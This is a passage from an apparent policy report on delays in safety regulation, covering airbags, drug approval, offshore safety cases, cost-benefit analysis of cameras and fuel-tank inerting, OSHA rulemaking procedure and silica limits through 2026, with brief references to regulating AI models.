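The ruling sent the matter back to the department without reinstating the requirement. In July 1984, Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule after what the U.S. Department of Justice's *Geier v. American Honda* calls "nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking, and litigation". The rule phased in passive restraints over four years from September 1986 and let manufacturers choose among devices. *5 Breyer Opinions in Auto Trucking Preemption Battles* (2022) notes that it covered only 10 percent of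 a manufacturer's cars for model year 1987. The U.S. Supreme Court (2000) explained that the department had rejected an airbags-only rule because safety fears might cause a backlash, and because a mix of devices would show which worked best and give manufacturers time to cut costs.

On 18 December 1991, Congress required airbags in all new cars and light trucks by 1 September 1998. Some manufacturers had already begun to install and advertise driver airbags voluntarily.

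| Period | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| July 1969 to July 1971 | 2.0 years | NHTSA's final standard |
| July 1971 to December 1976 | 5.4 years | Coleman's suspension |
| December 1976 to July 1984 | 7.6 years | Dole's rule, after the Adams rule, its repeal and *State Farm* |
| July 1984 to December 1991 | 7.4 years | The statute requiring airbags |
| December 1991 to September 1998 | 6.7 years | The compliance deadline |

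The total is just over 29 years. For ADS-B In and positive train control, most of the delay came before there was a formal proposal or a bill. Airbags had one almost at once, but it took more than 22 years to get from the first notice to a lasting requirement.

### When the firm must prove safety

American drug law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer instead of the agency. Since 1938, when Congress acted after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, a manufacturer has had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug is safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for similar approval of AI models, describes how the system grew stricter. The 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Amendments in 1962 extended this to 180 days and required clinical trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

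The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide shows why the burden of proof matters. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, turned down the application before scientists established that the drug caused birth defects. She could do so because the law required the manufacturer to satisfy her that the drug was safe. An agency with OSHA's burden would have had to show a significant risk first.

An agency with this power can often make a new safety test a condition of the next approval without having to prove that products already on sale are dangerous, so new products can follow a known practice after only a short delay. But people who would benefit from a new product have to wait for its approval. If a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, about 490 people whom it would have saved die during a 180-day review, and the trials before the review may take much longer. The review is worthwhile if it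 keeps out enough harmful or useless drugs to outweigh such losses. This is hard to measure because nobody can identify most of the patients whom an earlier approval would have saved.

Britain put a similar burden on the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea exploded and burned in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator be required to submit a "safety case" to the regulator. Regulations made in 1992 barred operators, after a transition period, from running an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

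In a safety case, a firm argues step by step, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe and asks whether the argument shows otherwise. The firm must explain why following a list of rules makes the system safe, not just show that it followed them. A regulator can therefore ask why a firm has left out a known practice even if no rule requires it.

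Unlike drug approval, the British regime covered platforms already in operation. This avoided the protection that the American backfit rule gives existing plants, but it meant that a rejected case could stop production. Operators must spend time and money preparing the case, and the regulator needs staff who understand the installation well enough to find the case's weaknesses. Critics cited by Buhl and colleagues warn that a weak case with a weak review gives false assurance. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but there is little empirical evidence that they reduce accidents. The evidence that shifting the burden makes firms justify their practices sooner is therefore better than the evidence that it makes them safer.

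### How much of the delay courts cause

Benzene is the clearest case for blaming the courts for delay. OSHA issued the 1 ppm limit in 1978 and issued its replacement more than nine years later. If the industry witness was right, keeping the old limit caused at most about three deaths in that time. OSHA thought the toll could be higher, but it lost because it could not say how much higher.

Courts did less to delay airbags than the length of the litigation suggests. The 1972 ruling on test dummies set the rule back, but Coleman's suspension and the Reagan administration's repeal delayed it longer. Judges upheld the Adams rule and overturned the repeal, but the repeal had already led manufacturers to stop preparing. In 1982 an appeals court suggested September 1983 as a new compliance date, and NHTSA replied that manufacturers could not be ready before September 1985. Most of the original airbag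 suppliers left the market during the years of stops and starts.

Defenders of judicial review argue that it prevents bad rules, and they can point to real mistakes. In 1977 OSHA based an emergency benzene limit partly on a study of two factories that wrongly suggested exposures there had been no higher than 15 ppm. A court blocked the limit before it took effect, and OSHA later accepted that the study did not show what it had claimed. In another case, a court struck down a standard for truck brakes because the equipment was unreliable on the road. Early airbags could kill children, a danger that could have justified more caution. Congress ordered NHTSA to reduce that danger in 1998, but no court had delayed the airbag rule because of it.

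When a court rejects a flawed rule, it usually leaves the old practice in place, flaws included. After OSHA lost the benzene case, the limit for workers went back to 10 ppm, with no intermediate limit of 5 ppm while the agency improved its evidence. Agencies build long records because they fear a challenge, but a long record does not guarantee that a rule will survive. OSHA's explanation of the benzene limit filled 184 printed pages, much of it about exposures well above 10 ppm, and still lacked the finding that the Court required.

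## The cost-benefit sum and the case for waiting

A rule that satisfies the courts can still stall if the practice it requires works but prevents too little harm for its price. Positive train control failed the cost-benefit test for this reason. A poor result also gives officials a reason, sometimes a good one, to wait for better evidence or cheaper equipment.

### How the sum works

The agency estimates what a rule would prevent each year, converts it into money, subtracts the cost and adds up the years:

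*N* = Σ (*vD*ₜ + *wI*ₜ + *M*ₜ − *K*ₜ) / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

The agency expects the rule to prevent *D*ₜ deaths, *I*ₜ injuries and *M*ₜ of property damage in year *t*, at a cost of *K*ₜ. It values each death at *v* and an average injury at *w*, and discounts future sums at a yearly rate *r*. The rule passes if *N* is positive.

The value *v* is the value of a statistical life, which the Department of Transportation defines as the extra cost people would bear for reductions in risk that together lower the expected number of deaths by one. The current figure in the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million in 2025 prices, adjusted for changes in prices and incomes. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. As the U.S. Coast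 Guard explains, the value of a statistical life is not the worth of any particular person's life.

The figure has risen a great deal from the $2.5 million the department began with in 1993 (Department of Transportation, *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*, 2008). Part of the rise is inflation, but a rule that fails the cost-benefit test in one decade can pass in another without any change in the practice itself. The figure is also open to political dispute. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance on it that was less than two years old, partly because the guidance appeared to inflate benefits to support the rules the agency wanted.

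Agencies discount future costs and benefits because money not spent on a rule could earn a return elsewhere. They usually show results at annual rates of 3 and 7 percent. A benefit of $1 million in 30 years counts as about $412,000 today at 3 percent and $131,000 at 7 percent. Discounting therefore makes rules look less worthwhile if they cost money at once and prevent harm much later.

Rare disasters count for little in the sum, mainly because it multiplies the harm by its probability. An accident that kills 200 people once in 50 years counts as four deaths a year, worth about $57 million at the current value. Leaving aside injuries and damage, equipment that would prevent the accident fails the test if it costs more than that each year. The formula gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together. Rare accidents also leave few cases from which to estimate the probability, so an opponent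 can always argue for a lower one.

### Rear-view cameras

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) estimated that reversing vehicles killed 267 people a year in the United States, 210 of them in accidents involving cars and other light vehicles. Children under five accounted for 31 percent of the deaths, and the driver was often a parent or carer. The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act, named after a two-year-old whose father had reversed over him, became law in February 2008. It gave NHTSA three years to issue a rule expanding the area that drivers must be able to see behind them.

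NHTSA proposed a rear visibility rule in December 2010. In its Federal Register (2010) notice, the agency acknowledged that only a camera and a display seemed able to meet the proposed rule in the near term. It then missed the February 2011 deadline and several later dates. It finished the rule on 31 March 2014, more than three years late according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles to Possess Rear Visibility Technology* (2014). By then, consumer groups had sued over the delay (American Action Forum, *Regulation Review*).

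| NHTSA's estimates in the 2014 rule | |
|---|---|
| Deaths prevented a year once every light vehicle has a camera | 58 to 69 |
| New vehicles expected to have cameras by 2018 without the rule | 73 percent |
| Deaths prevented a year by equipping the other 27 percent | 13 to 15 |
| Injuries prevented a year by equipping the other 27 percent | 1,125 to 1,332 |
| Annual benefits of equipping them | $265 million to $396 million |
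| Annual cost of equipping them | $546 million to $620 million |

The costs were 1.4 to 2.1 times the benefits, depending on the discount rate and the type of camera. NHTSA issued the rule because the Act required it, much as the FRA had done with positive train control. NHTSA had tested cheaper equipment, but drivers either ignored the warnings from parking sensors or paused briefly and kept reversing. The view in extra mirrors was too small and distorted.

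NHTSA's highest estimate of the rule's annual cost fell from $2.36 billion in the proposal to $924 million in the final rule, according to the American Action Forum. By then, NHTSA had taken cameras apart to price every component, and many more carmakers were fitting them. NHTSA counted neither the costs nor the benefits of cameras that carmakers would have fitted anyway. But it could not tell how many carmakers had acted because they expected the rule, so it may have attributed to the market some cameras that were fitted because of the Act. When the agency assumed that only 59 percent of vehicles would have had cameras without the Act, costs and benefits both rose by about half, and costs still exceeded benefits.

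The extra years of study changed the numbers and some technical details, but not the decision. NHTSA held two comment periods and two public meetings, ran new tests with drivers, and concluded that nothing it had learned supported abandoning its 2010 approach. The Act allowed carmakers up to four years to comply, and NHTSA gave them all four, so full compliance came on 1 May 2018 instead of early 2015.

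By the agency's figures, equipping three more years' worth of new vehicles would have cost at least $1.6 billion and prevented at least 40 to 45 deaths over those vehicles' lifetimes. It would probably have prevented more, since fewer vehicles had cameras in 2015 than in 2018. On this sum, the delay saved more than it lost, so anyone who thinks it was a scandal has to explain what the sum left out.

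### Fuel tanks that cannot explode

On 17 July 1996 the centre fuel tank of TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded soon after take-off from New York, and all 230 people aboard died. Investigators never determined the ignition source with certainty. In December 1996 the NTSB asked the FAA to require changes to prevent explosive mixtures of fuel vapour and air in aircraft tanks. One method is inerting, which fills the empty part of a tank with nitrogen until there is too little oxygen for the vapour to burn.

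The first estimates were discouraging. Lopez reported one airline executive's claim that inerting would cost US airlines alone $19 billion. Manufacturers, airlines, pilots and regulators estimated in the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (1998) that on-board inerting or protective foam would cost at least $20 billion over ten years. The FAA estimated that the accidents expected in those years would cost $2 billion.

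A second group studied inerting alone. The Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Fuel Tank Inerting Harmonization Working Group Final Report* (2001) found no system whose benefits reasonably balanced its costs. It proposed no rule and asked for more research. Carol Carmody, acting chairman of the NTSB, told FlightGlobal that she was disappointed and pointed out that a Boeing 737 had recently exploded in Thailand.

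The FAA did do the research. John Goglia, a former NTSB member, said in HeraldNet's *Breakthroughs led to airliner fuel-tank safety device* that the system became affordable after FAA engineers and other experts developed a lightweight nitrogen generator in 2002. It had none of the moving parts of military systems and weighed about 106 pounds on a Boeing 737. Navy research also indicated that a tank was safe with 12 percent oxygen instead of 10, so the equipment could be even smaller.

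The FAA proposed a rule in November 2005 and issued it in July 2008. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) put the cost at $1.012 billion after discounting. The rule covered about 5,100 Boeing and Airbus aircraft, while the group behind the 1998 estimate of $20 billion also considered business jets and regional aircraft, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But the FAA considered the new technology "vastly cheaper than originally thought".

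The benefit side shows how a rare disaster passes through the formula:

1. Passenger aircraft with the riskier tanks would fly 364 million hours by 2042. At one explosion per 100 million hours, that means 3.64 explosions.
2. Earlier rules against sparks and other ignition sources would prevent half of them, leaving 1.82.
3. Some aircraft would fly for years before getting the equipment, so the rule would prevent 1.52.
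4. Each explosion would cost about $1 billion on average. This included $5.5 million for each death and the loss to airlines when frightened passengers stayed at home.
5. Discounted at 7 percent, the total benefit was $657 million, about two-thirds of the cost.

FAA also recalculated the result with different assumptions.

| Assumption changed (figures in millions) | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
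| None | $657 | $1,012 | −$355 |
| Discount rate of 3 percent instead of 7 | $1,141 | $1,509 | −$368 |
| $8 million per death instead of $5.5 million | $828 | $1,012 | −$184 |
| Earlier rules prevent 25 percent of explosions instead of 50 | $989 | $1,012 | −$23 |
| Earlier rules prevent 75 percent instead of 50 | $330 | $1,012 | −$682 |

The lower discount rate hardly helped, because it also raised the present value of the costs, which included decades of extra fuel and replacement parts for the airlines. The estimate depended far more on how well the earlier rules would work, which nobody could measure. The airlines' trade association said those rules would prevent 90 percent of explosions but offered no data. Sandia National Laboratories thought the FAA's estimate of 50 percent was reasonable.

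If the FAA's figures are extended in a straight line, the rule would have broken even with each death valued at almost $11 million. The current value of $14.2 million is roughly $9 million in the 2007 prices that the FAA used, so the rule would still fall slightly short.

The FAA adopted this rule although Congress had not ordered it, and declared that the benefits justified the costs. It argued that an average of 1.52 accidents is misleading because accidents come in whole numbers. Preventing one mid-air explosion by 2012, on an aircraft with 190 people aboard, would repay the cost of the rule. The FAA calculated a 26 percent chance that benefits would exceed costs.

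This argument is weaker than it seems, because most measures against disasters pay for themselves if the disaster would otherwise have happened soon. The FAA gave a plainer reason elsewhere in the rule: it tries to remove catastrophic risks whenever a practicable solution exists. The system allows for such judgements. Under U.S. Coast Guard guidance for economists, for example, the cost-benefit sum alone should not decide whether a rule is justified.

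The FAA expected airlines to finish modifying their existing aircraft in 2017, which made the delay about 21 years. The research that made the equipment affordable took place in the first nine of those years, before the formal proposal.

### Child seats on aircraft

In the United States, a child under two may fly free on an adult's lap, though an adult cannot hold on to a child in a serious crash. After a child travelling this way died in a crash at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, the NTSB asked the FAA to require a proper restraint for every passenger. The FAA refused in 2005. It argued that some parents would drive rather than buy another ticket, and that driving is more dangerous for the whole family.

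Newman, Johnston and Grossman estimated in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes* (2003) that child seats would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in American air crashes. If more than about 5 to 10 percent of the families drove instead, the extra road deaths would exceed the deaths prevented in the air. Even if no family switched, each dollar added to the price of a family's round trip would add about $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. At $200 a trip, that is nearly $1.3 billion per death prevented, about 90 times the current value of a statistical life.

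The NTSB disputed the claim about driving, and the number of families who would switch is uncertain. Airlines could also reduce the effect by selling cheap seats for infants. But so few deaths occur in the air that even a small shift to the roads would cause more deaths than the rule prevented. The refusal to require child seats, though they are a known safety practice, therefore looks sound on the evidence available.

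### When waiting is worth more than acting

An agency may also have grounds to postpone a rule that passes the cost-benefit test. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the underlying argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how valuable it will be if left alone. Development cannot be undone, so it destroys the chance to use what people learn later, and they argued that this loss should count as a cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that can postpone an investment has something like a financial option, which it gives up by investing. The investment should therefore be worth more than its price before the firm commits.

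A regulator faces a similar choice if a mandate would make firms spend money they cannot recover. Suppose the mandate costs *C* and the practice works with probability *p*. If it works, it would prevent harm worth *B* in total. While the regulator waits to find out whether it works, harm worth *H* occurs that the practice would have prevented.

- Acting now is worth *pB* − *C*.
- Waiting is worth *p*(*B* − *H* − *C*), because the regulator imposes the cost only if the practice turns out to work.

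If the practice would still be worth requiring later, so that *B* − *H* is greater than *C*, waiting is better when

(1 − *p*)*C* > *pH*.

The left side is the expected waste that waiting avoids, and the right side is the expected harm it allows. For example, a practice might have an even chance of working, cost 100 and, if it works, prevent a total harm of 260.

| Harm during the wait | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
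|---|---|---|
| *H* = 20 | 0.5 × 260 − 100 = 30 | 0.5 × (260 − 20 − 100) = 70 |
| *H* = 150 | 0.5 × 260 − 100 = 30 | 0.5 × (260 − 150 − 100) = 5 |

The two choices are worth the same when *H* is 100. Acting now is worth 30 in both rows, so the mandate passes an ordinary cost-benefit test today. A regulator who postpones it in the first row is not ignoring the evidence.

The condition assumes above all that waiting will settle whether the practice works. Suppose instead that the regulator might learn nothing and would then require the practice anyway. With *H* at 20, waiting is worth only 20 if the regulator learns nothing, which is less than acting now. Waiting is then better only if the chance of learning the answer is above one in five. This argument gives little support to an agency that postpones a rule without paying for research, collecting accident data or running a trial. Sometimes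 an agency would learn more by requiring the practice than by waiting, particularly if it can begin with a few firms.

The formula also assumes that *H* is a loss society can absorb and later weigh against savings. That is reasonable for occasional accidents, but it is a poor guide to a harm from which society could not recover, as some researchers fear from advanced AI. In Arrow and Fisher's own example, the irreversible step was the development, so their reasoning favoured protection, unlike most industry arguments for delay, and deaths are irreversible too. Waiting would also be worth less than the formula suggests if firms could recover part of their spending after a repeal.

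NHTSA's tests had already established that rear-view cameras worked, so *p* was close to 1, the expected waste was close to zero, and the condition for waiting failed. The doubt was whether cameras were worth their price, and Congress had settled that question in 2008. Further study could still improve the design of the rule, but it was unlikely to change the decision.

Inerting was also very likely to work, but its cost could fall. If waiting reduces the cost from *C* to *C*′, the left side of the condition increases by *p*(*C* − *C*′). For a practice that is certain to work, waiting is better whenever the saving exceeds the harm during the wait. On the 1998 figures, a fall of just over a tenth in the $20 billion cost would have outweighed the harm from ten years of accidents. The delay looks defensible on this reasoning, though partly by luck, because a second mid-air explosion like that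 of TWA 800 could easily have happened in those years.

### Objections to the method

Critics object that agencies count only the benefits they can price. NHTSA acknowledged doing this with cameras. It could not put a dollar value on the grief of parents who run over their own child, so it left that grief out of its figures. Defenders of the method reply that an agency can calculate how large the missing benefits would have to be to justify a rule. In NHTSA's main estimates, costs exceeded the counted benefits by $202 million to $281 million a year. Divided among the 13 to 15 deaths prevented, that is roughly $13 million to $22 million per death, on top of the value the agency already assigns to a life. The calculation narrows the disagreement to whether the uncounted benefits are worth that much.

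Agencies can also leave out harms that a safety rule would cause. Nitrogen can suffocate mechanics who enter an inerted tank, and the FAA had to address that risk in its rule. The child-seat case depends entirely on deaths that would occur outside the aircraft. Such trade-offs would still exist if regulators stopped doing the cost-benefit sum, but regulators might miss them.

Another objection is that the cost figures often come from the companies that would have to pay. Asian airlines told the FAA that fitting an Airbus with inerting equipment would cost between $600,000 and about $1 million. The FAA used a supplier's prices and estimated $110,000 to $250,000. Companies have a reason to guess high, and even an honest estimate made before a rule cannot account for inventions that the rule will prompt.

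Comparisons of estimated and actual costs partly support this objection. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) examined 28 rules and found that regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of only three. But for rules from the environmental and workplace safety agencies, regulators had underestimated the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed about as often as they had overestimated it. Total costs were lower than estimated largely because the rules achieved less than expected, for instance because some firms did not comply. In those cases the agency had probably overestimated the benefits too.

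Some costs also turn out higher than the regulator expected. The FAA's estimate for inerting rose from $808 million in the proposal to $1.012 billion in the final rule, partly because the price of fuel had doubled. By their own count, the railroads spent about three times as much on positive train control as the FRA had expected, excluding maintenance. Firms had to fit both systems to vehicles already in service. The estimated cost fell for cameras, which went into new cars that manufacturers were already redesigning.

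## The rulemaking procedure and the years it takes

Congress can order an agency to disregard a poor cost-benefit result, as it did with train control and rear-view cameras, but the agency still has to write the rule. OSHA takes almost eight years on average to issue a rule, and more than half of that time passes before it publishes a proposal.

### From the first notice to the lawsuit

OSHA usually starts with a request for information or an advance notice that it is considering a rule. The effort can stall at this stage without announcement if staff move to other work. Officials told GAO that the political appointee who heads OSHA typically stays about three years, and that new appointees tend to change the agency's priorities. An average rule therefore needs the support of about three heads in a row.

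Staff then draft the rule and collect the evidence for it. They estimate the risk to workers, as the *Benzene* ruling requires, and must show that employers in each affected industry have the technology to comply and can afford to do so. Sometimes nobody has records of how firms use a chemical, so staff or contractors visit workplaces, generally only with the employer's permission. A survey would reach more firms, but officials said that designing one and getting White House approval takes at least a year.

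If the rule would significantly affect many small businesses, OSHA must put the draft to a panel that hears from their representatives. Officials estimated that this adds about eight months and thought it duplicated the later public hearing. The White House's regulatory office, OIRA, then reviews the draft. It generally has 90 days but can take much longer.

OSHA publishes the proposal and takes written comments only after that. It also holds a public hearing, where an administrative law judge presides and may let participants cross-examine one another. Staff must then review the whole record, revise the text and send it back to OIRA before OSHA can issue the final rule.

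Congress can still overturn the final rule, as it did with OSHA's 2000 ergonomics rule, which dealt with muscle and joint injuries. Opponents also have 60 days to sue. Courts ask whether "substantial evidence" supports an OSHA rule, which is generally a stricter test than the "arbitrary and capricious" one that most agencies face.

Even a rule that nobody opposes can take years. Michael Silverstein, a former OSHA director of policy who had also run Washington State's workplace safety programme, described one such case to a Senate committee (*Testimony of Michael Silverstein, MD, MPH*, 2012). The parties negotiating OSHA's crane rule agreed on it unanimously in 2004, but OSHA did not issue it until 2010. Nearly 500 people died in crane accidents in between, though the rule would not have saved all of them. The case is good evidence that the procedure itself causes delay.

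### What GAO measured

In a 2012 study, GAO examined all 58 standards that OSHA issued between 1981 and 2010 and considered significant. It measured the time from OSHA's first public notice, or the standard's first appearance on the agency's published agenda, to the final rule. It also interviewed officials and outside experts about the causes of delay.

| Period | Standards issued | Average months from start to final rule | Average months from proposal to final rule |
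|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
| All, including one in 2010 | 58 | 93 | 39 |

The quickest of these OSHA rules took 15 months to complete, and the slowest, on scaffolds in construction, took 19 years. On average, OSHA spent 54 months developing a proposal and another 39 months finishing the rule. These figures probably understate the delay because they leave out unfinished rules, such as one on silica that OSHA had been working on since 1997. They also exclude the time firms had to comply after a rule was final.

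The 15-month rule shows one risk of going fast. In 1989 OSHA tried to set or update exposure limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. Labor Department officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards again. According to Silverstein, OSHA's rules for more than 400 dangerous chemicals were almost 40 years old in 2012.

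### Whether deadlines caused the speed

For nine of the 58 standards, Congress or a court had set a timetable. Those nine took 55 months on average, which implies an average of about 100 months for the other 49. The timetables may not account for all of the difference, because at least three of the nine also came with exemptions from some of the usual steps. In 2000, for example, Congress gave OSHA six months to make specified changes to its rule on blood-borne infections, mainly to protect healthcare workers from needle injuries. OSHA met the deadline, but Congress had excused it from the usual procedure, and staff had already done some of the work.

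However, six of the nine were health standards, which several experts told GAO are harder to issue than safety standards. Courts also tend to impose timetables on rules that are already badly late, which would raise the group's average. Deadlines therefore probably caused some of the 45-month difference, but GAO's comparison cannot show how much.

A deadline for one rule can also slow down others, so an agency may not finish more rules overall. OSHA normally assigns about five people to a new standard. To finish the ergonomics rule within a year of proposing it, it used nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office, half its economists, and seven or eight lawyers. Work on several other standards suffered. That push came from OSHA's leaders, but officials at the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates mines, said statutory deadlines have a similar effect.

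### Emergency standards

Congress gave OSHA a way to skip most of these steps. The agency can issue an emergency temporary standard that takes effect immediately if workers face "grave danger" from a toxic substance or new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. It then has six months to replace the emergency standard with a permanent one.

OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts suspended or struck down five of them at least in part. The last one lowered the limit for asbestos. OSHA estimated that six months under the new limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths, but a court found the projection too uncertain to establish a grave danger over so short a period. The judges also thought that OSHA could get many of the same benefits by enforcing the old limit better. After that, the agency generally refused petitions for emergency standards.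 Even if it could prove an emergency, it would have had only six months to do work that normally takes years.

The power to issue emergency standards is easier to use in a narrower setting. MSHA issued five between 1987 and GAO's study, and nobody challenged them in court. It regulates a single industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year, and faces the more lenient test in court.

OSHA used its emergency power again in June 2021, issuing a COVID-19 standard for healthcare employers that covered measures such as masks and ventilation. It could not finish a permanent version in time, withdrew most of the emergency standard that December, and abandoned the permanent one in January 2025.

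In November 2021, OSHA issued a second standard, which required employers with at least 100 workers to mandate either vaccination or weekly tests and masks. OSHA estimated that it would save more than 6,500 lives in six months. The Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022, by six votes to three, in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*. The majority thought the challengers would probably win because Congress had authorised OSHA to regulate workplace dangers, whereas COVID-19 was a danger of everyday life. OSHA withdrew the standard the same month. Unlike the asbestos standard, this one failed because of doubts about OSHA's authority rather than its evidence, so a larger estimate of lives saved would not have helped.

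### Suits for unreasonable delay

After OSHA withdrew the healthcare standard, a nurses' union asked the D.C. Circuit to order the agency to issue a permanent one. The court refused in August 2022 because the law left that decision to OSHA. Judges can compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", but they seldom do. The Supreme Court ruled in 2004 that they can compel only a specific action that the law requires, so this power is of little use against an agency that has never committed itself to a rule.

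When an agency has such a duty, judges usually apply a test that the D.C. Circuit set out in 1984. They tolerate less delay if Congress set a timetable or if lives are at stake, but they also consider what other work the agency would have to put aside. In 1991 the same court refused to order the FDA to speed up its decisions on Barr Laboratories' generic drug applications, even though the agency had missed a statutory deadline, because an order would only have moved Barr ahead of other companies in the queue.

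OSHA lost one such case over hexavalent chromium, a group of industrial compounds that cause lung cancer. A union and the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned for a stricter limit in 1993. A federal appeals court declined to intervene in 1998, then found the delay unreasonable in December 2002 and put OSHA on a timetable. The agency issued the rule in February 2006. The order appears to have worked, since OSHA finished the rule in just over three years after publishing no proposal in the previous nine, but the petitioners needed those nine years to get it.

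### Silica, from 1974 to 2026

Silica is the main ingredient of sand and many rocks. Drilling or cutting these rocks releases a fine dust that scars the lungs (silicosis) and can cause lung cancer. People have known of the lung damage since ancient times. KFF Health News' *Black Lung Disease Remains a Threat, but Federal Officials Delay Effort* describes the Hawks Nest Tunnel in West Virginia, where about 3,000 men began drilling through sandstone in 1930 and more than 750 died from the dust.

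OSHA adopted its first silica limit in 1972 from an older industry standard. Two years later the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research body that advises OSHA, called that limit inadequate and recommended 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. OSHA published an advance notice that year, but no proposal followed. It resumed work in 1997 and submitted a draft to a small-business panel in 2003. In February 2011 it sent a proposal to OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, which held it for two and a half years.

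OSHA proposed the rule in September 2013 and issued it in March 2016, setting the limit NIOSH had recommended 42 years earlier. A federal appeals court rejected the industry's challenge in 2017. Most employers had to comply by June 2018.

Silverstein had calculated that a 41-year delay would result in nearly 2,500 preventable deaths, based on OSHA's preliminary estimate that the rule would prevent 60 deaths a year. The true figure is very uncertain. Silica diseases can take decades to develop, so a rule issued in 1974 would have prevented few deaths at first. But OSHA estimated in 2016 that the rule would prevent more than 600 deaths a year once it had taken full effect.

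OSHA's rule did not cover mines. MSHA proposed the same limit for them in July 2023 and published the final rule in April 2024. Coal mines had until 14 April 2025 to comply, and other mines until 8 April 2026. Mining associations sued, and three days before the first deadline, a federal appeals court suspended both deadlines until it had decided the case. According to Barab, a workplace safety campaigner, MSHA also postponed enforcement, first by four months and then by two.

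In April 2026 MSHA indefinitely delayed its silica rule changes for non-coal mines. Bradley (2026), in *Delay Of Silica Rule Amendments, Pending Judicial Review*, called the delay "a mere formality" because the court had already suspended the deadlines. MSHA's *Lowering Miners' Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica and Improving Respiratory Protection* (2026) gives the same reason for issuing the delay without public comment or White House review.

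| Interval | Workplaces under OSHA | Mines |
|---|---|---|
| *t*₂, recommendation to proposal | 1974 to 2013, 39 years | 1974 to 2023, 49 years |
| *t*₃, proposal to final rule | 2013 to 2016, 2.5 years | 2023 to 2024, 9 months |
| *t*₄, final rule to full compliance | 2016 to 2018 for most employers, 2 years | Unfinished; suspended since April 2025 |

MSHA is now rewriting the mine rule. Safety+Health's *MSHA to 'reconsider' rule on protecting miners from silica exposure* reported that the agency told the court in November 2025 it would reconsider parts of the rule. MSHA sent a draft to the White House in May 2026 and published the proposal on 12 November, with comments open until 11 January 2027. The proposal keeps the limit of 50 micrograms but would let operators decide how often to test the air. WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026) reports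 that MSHA would fine a mine only if the agency's own sample was at least 21 percent over the limit, or about 60 micrograms. New miners outside the coal industry would no longer have to take an initial medical exam, which doctors can later use to determine whether mining caused a disease. MSHA estimates that the changes would save the industry $28.7 million a year.

The revision must go through the same procedure as the rule it would change, which normally protects a finished rule from a quick reversal. Former MSHA officials told Bloomberg Law (*Biden-Era Silica Rule a Steep Test for Trump Deregulatory Push*, 2025) that opponents could also invoke the Mine Act's clause against reducing miners' protection. But while the court's suspension lasts, slow rulemaking keeps the old limit of roughly 100 micrograms in force. Emily Sarver, a mining expert at Virginia Tech, told Grist (*As black lung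 disease surges, the Trump administration proposes ‘deregulatory’ protections*) that she would rather see the proposal go ahead than wait years longer for a tighter limit. In August 2026 NIOSH reported that almost one in three central Appalachian miners with at least 25 years underground had black lung disease, up from fewer than one in ten in 1999. Silica is a leading cause of that increase.

Procedure explains only part of this history. MSHA has an easier legal test to meet than OSHA and regulates only mines. It turned its proposal into a rule in nine months, but it published that proposal ten years after OSHA published its own. Most of the delay in mines came before the formal steps that critics of rulemaking usually blame.

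### Has procedure "ossified" rulemaking?

*Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), by the law professor Thomas McGarity, is the best-known statement of those critics' view. McGarity argued that demanding judges, White House review and required analyses had ossified rulemaking, making it rigid and slow. Agencies respond by attempting fewer rules and relying on informal guidance. They also leave outdated rules alone, as with OSHA's old chemical limits, because reopening a rule means starting the whole process again.

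Case histories cannot prove that White House review generally slows rulemaking. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) points out that a delay that looks like the White House's fault may come from uncertainty about the policy or disagreement inside the agency. It cites a 1992 study in which Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong examined 150 environmental rules and found hardly any association between White House review and the time a rule took.

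*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) tested the claim that procedural requirements slow rulemaking across all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It concluded that the results "largely disconfirm" the claim. Agencies issued many rules fairly quickly, and procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect weakened or reversed for proposals that had been open a long time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) reached a similar conclusion for 1950 to 1990.

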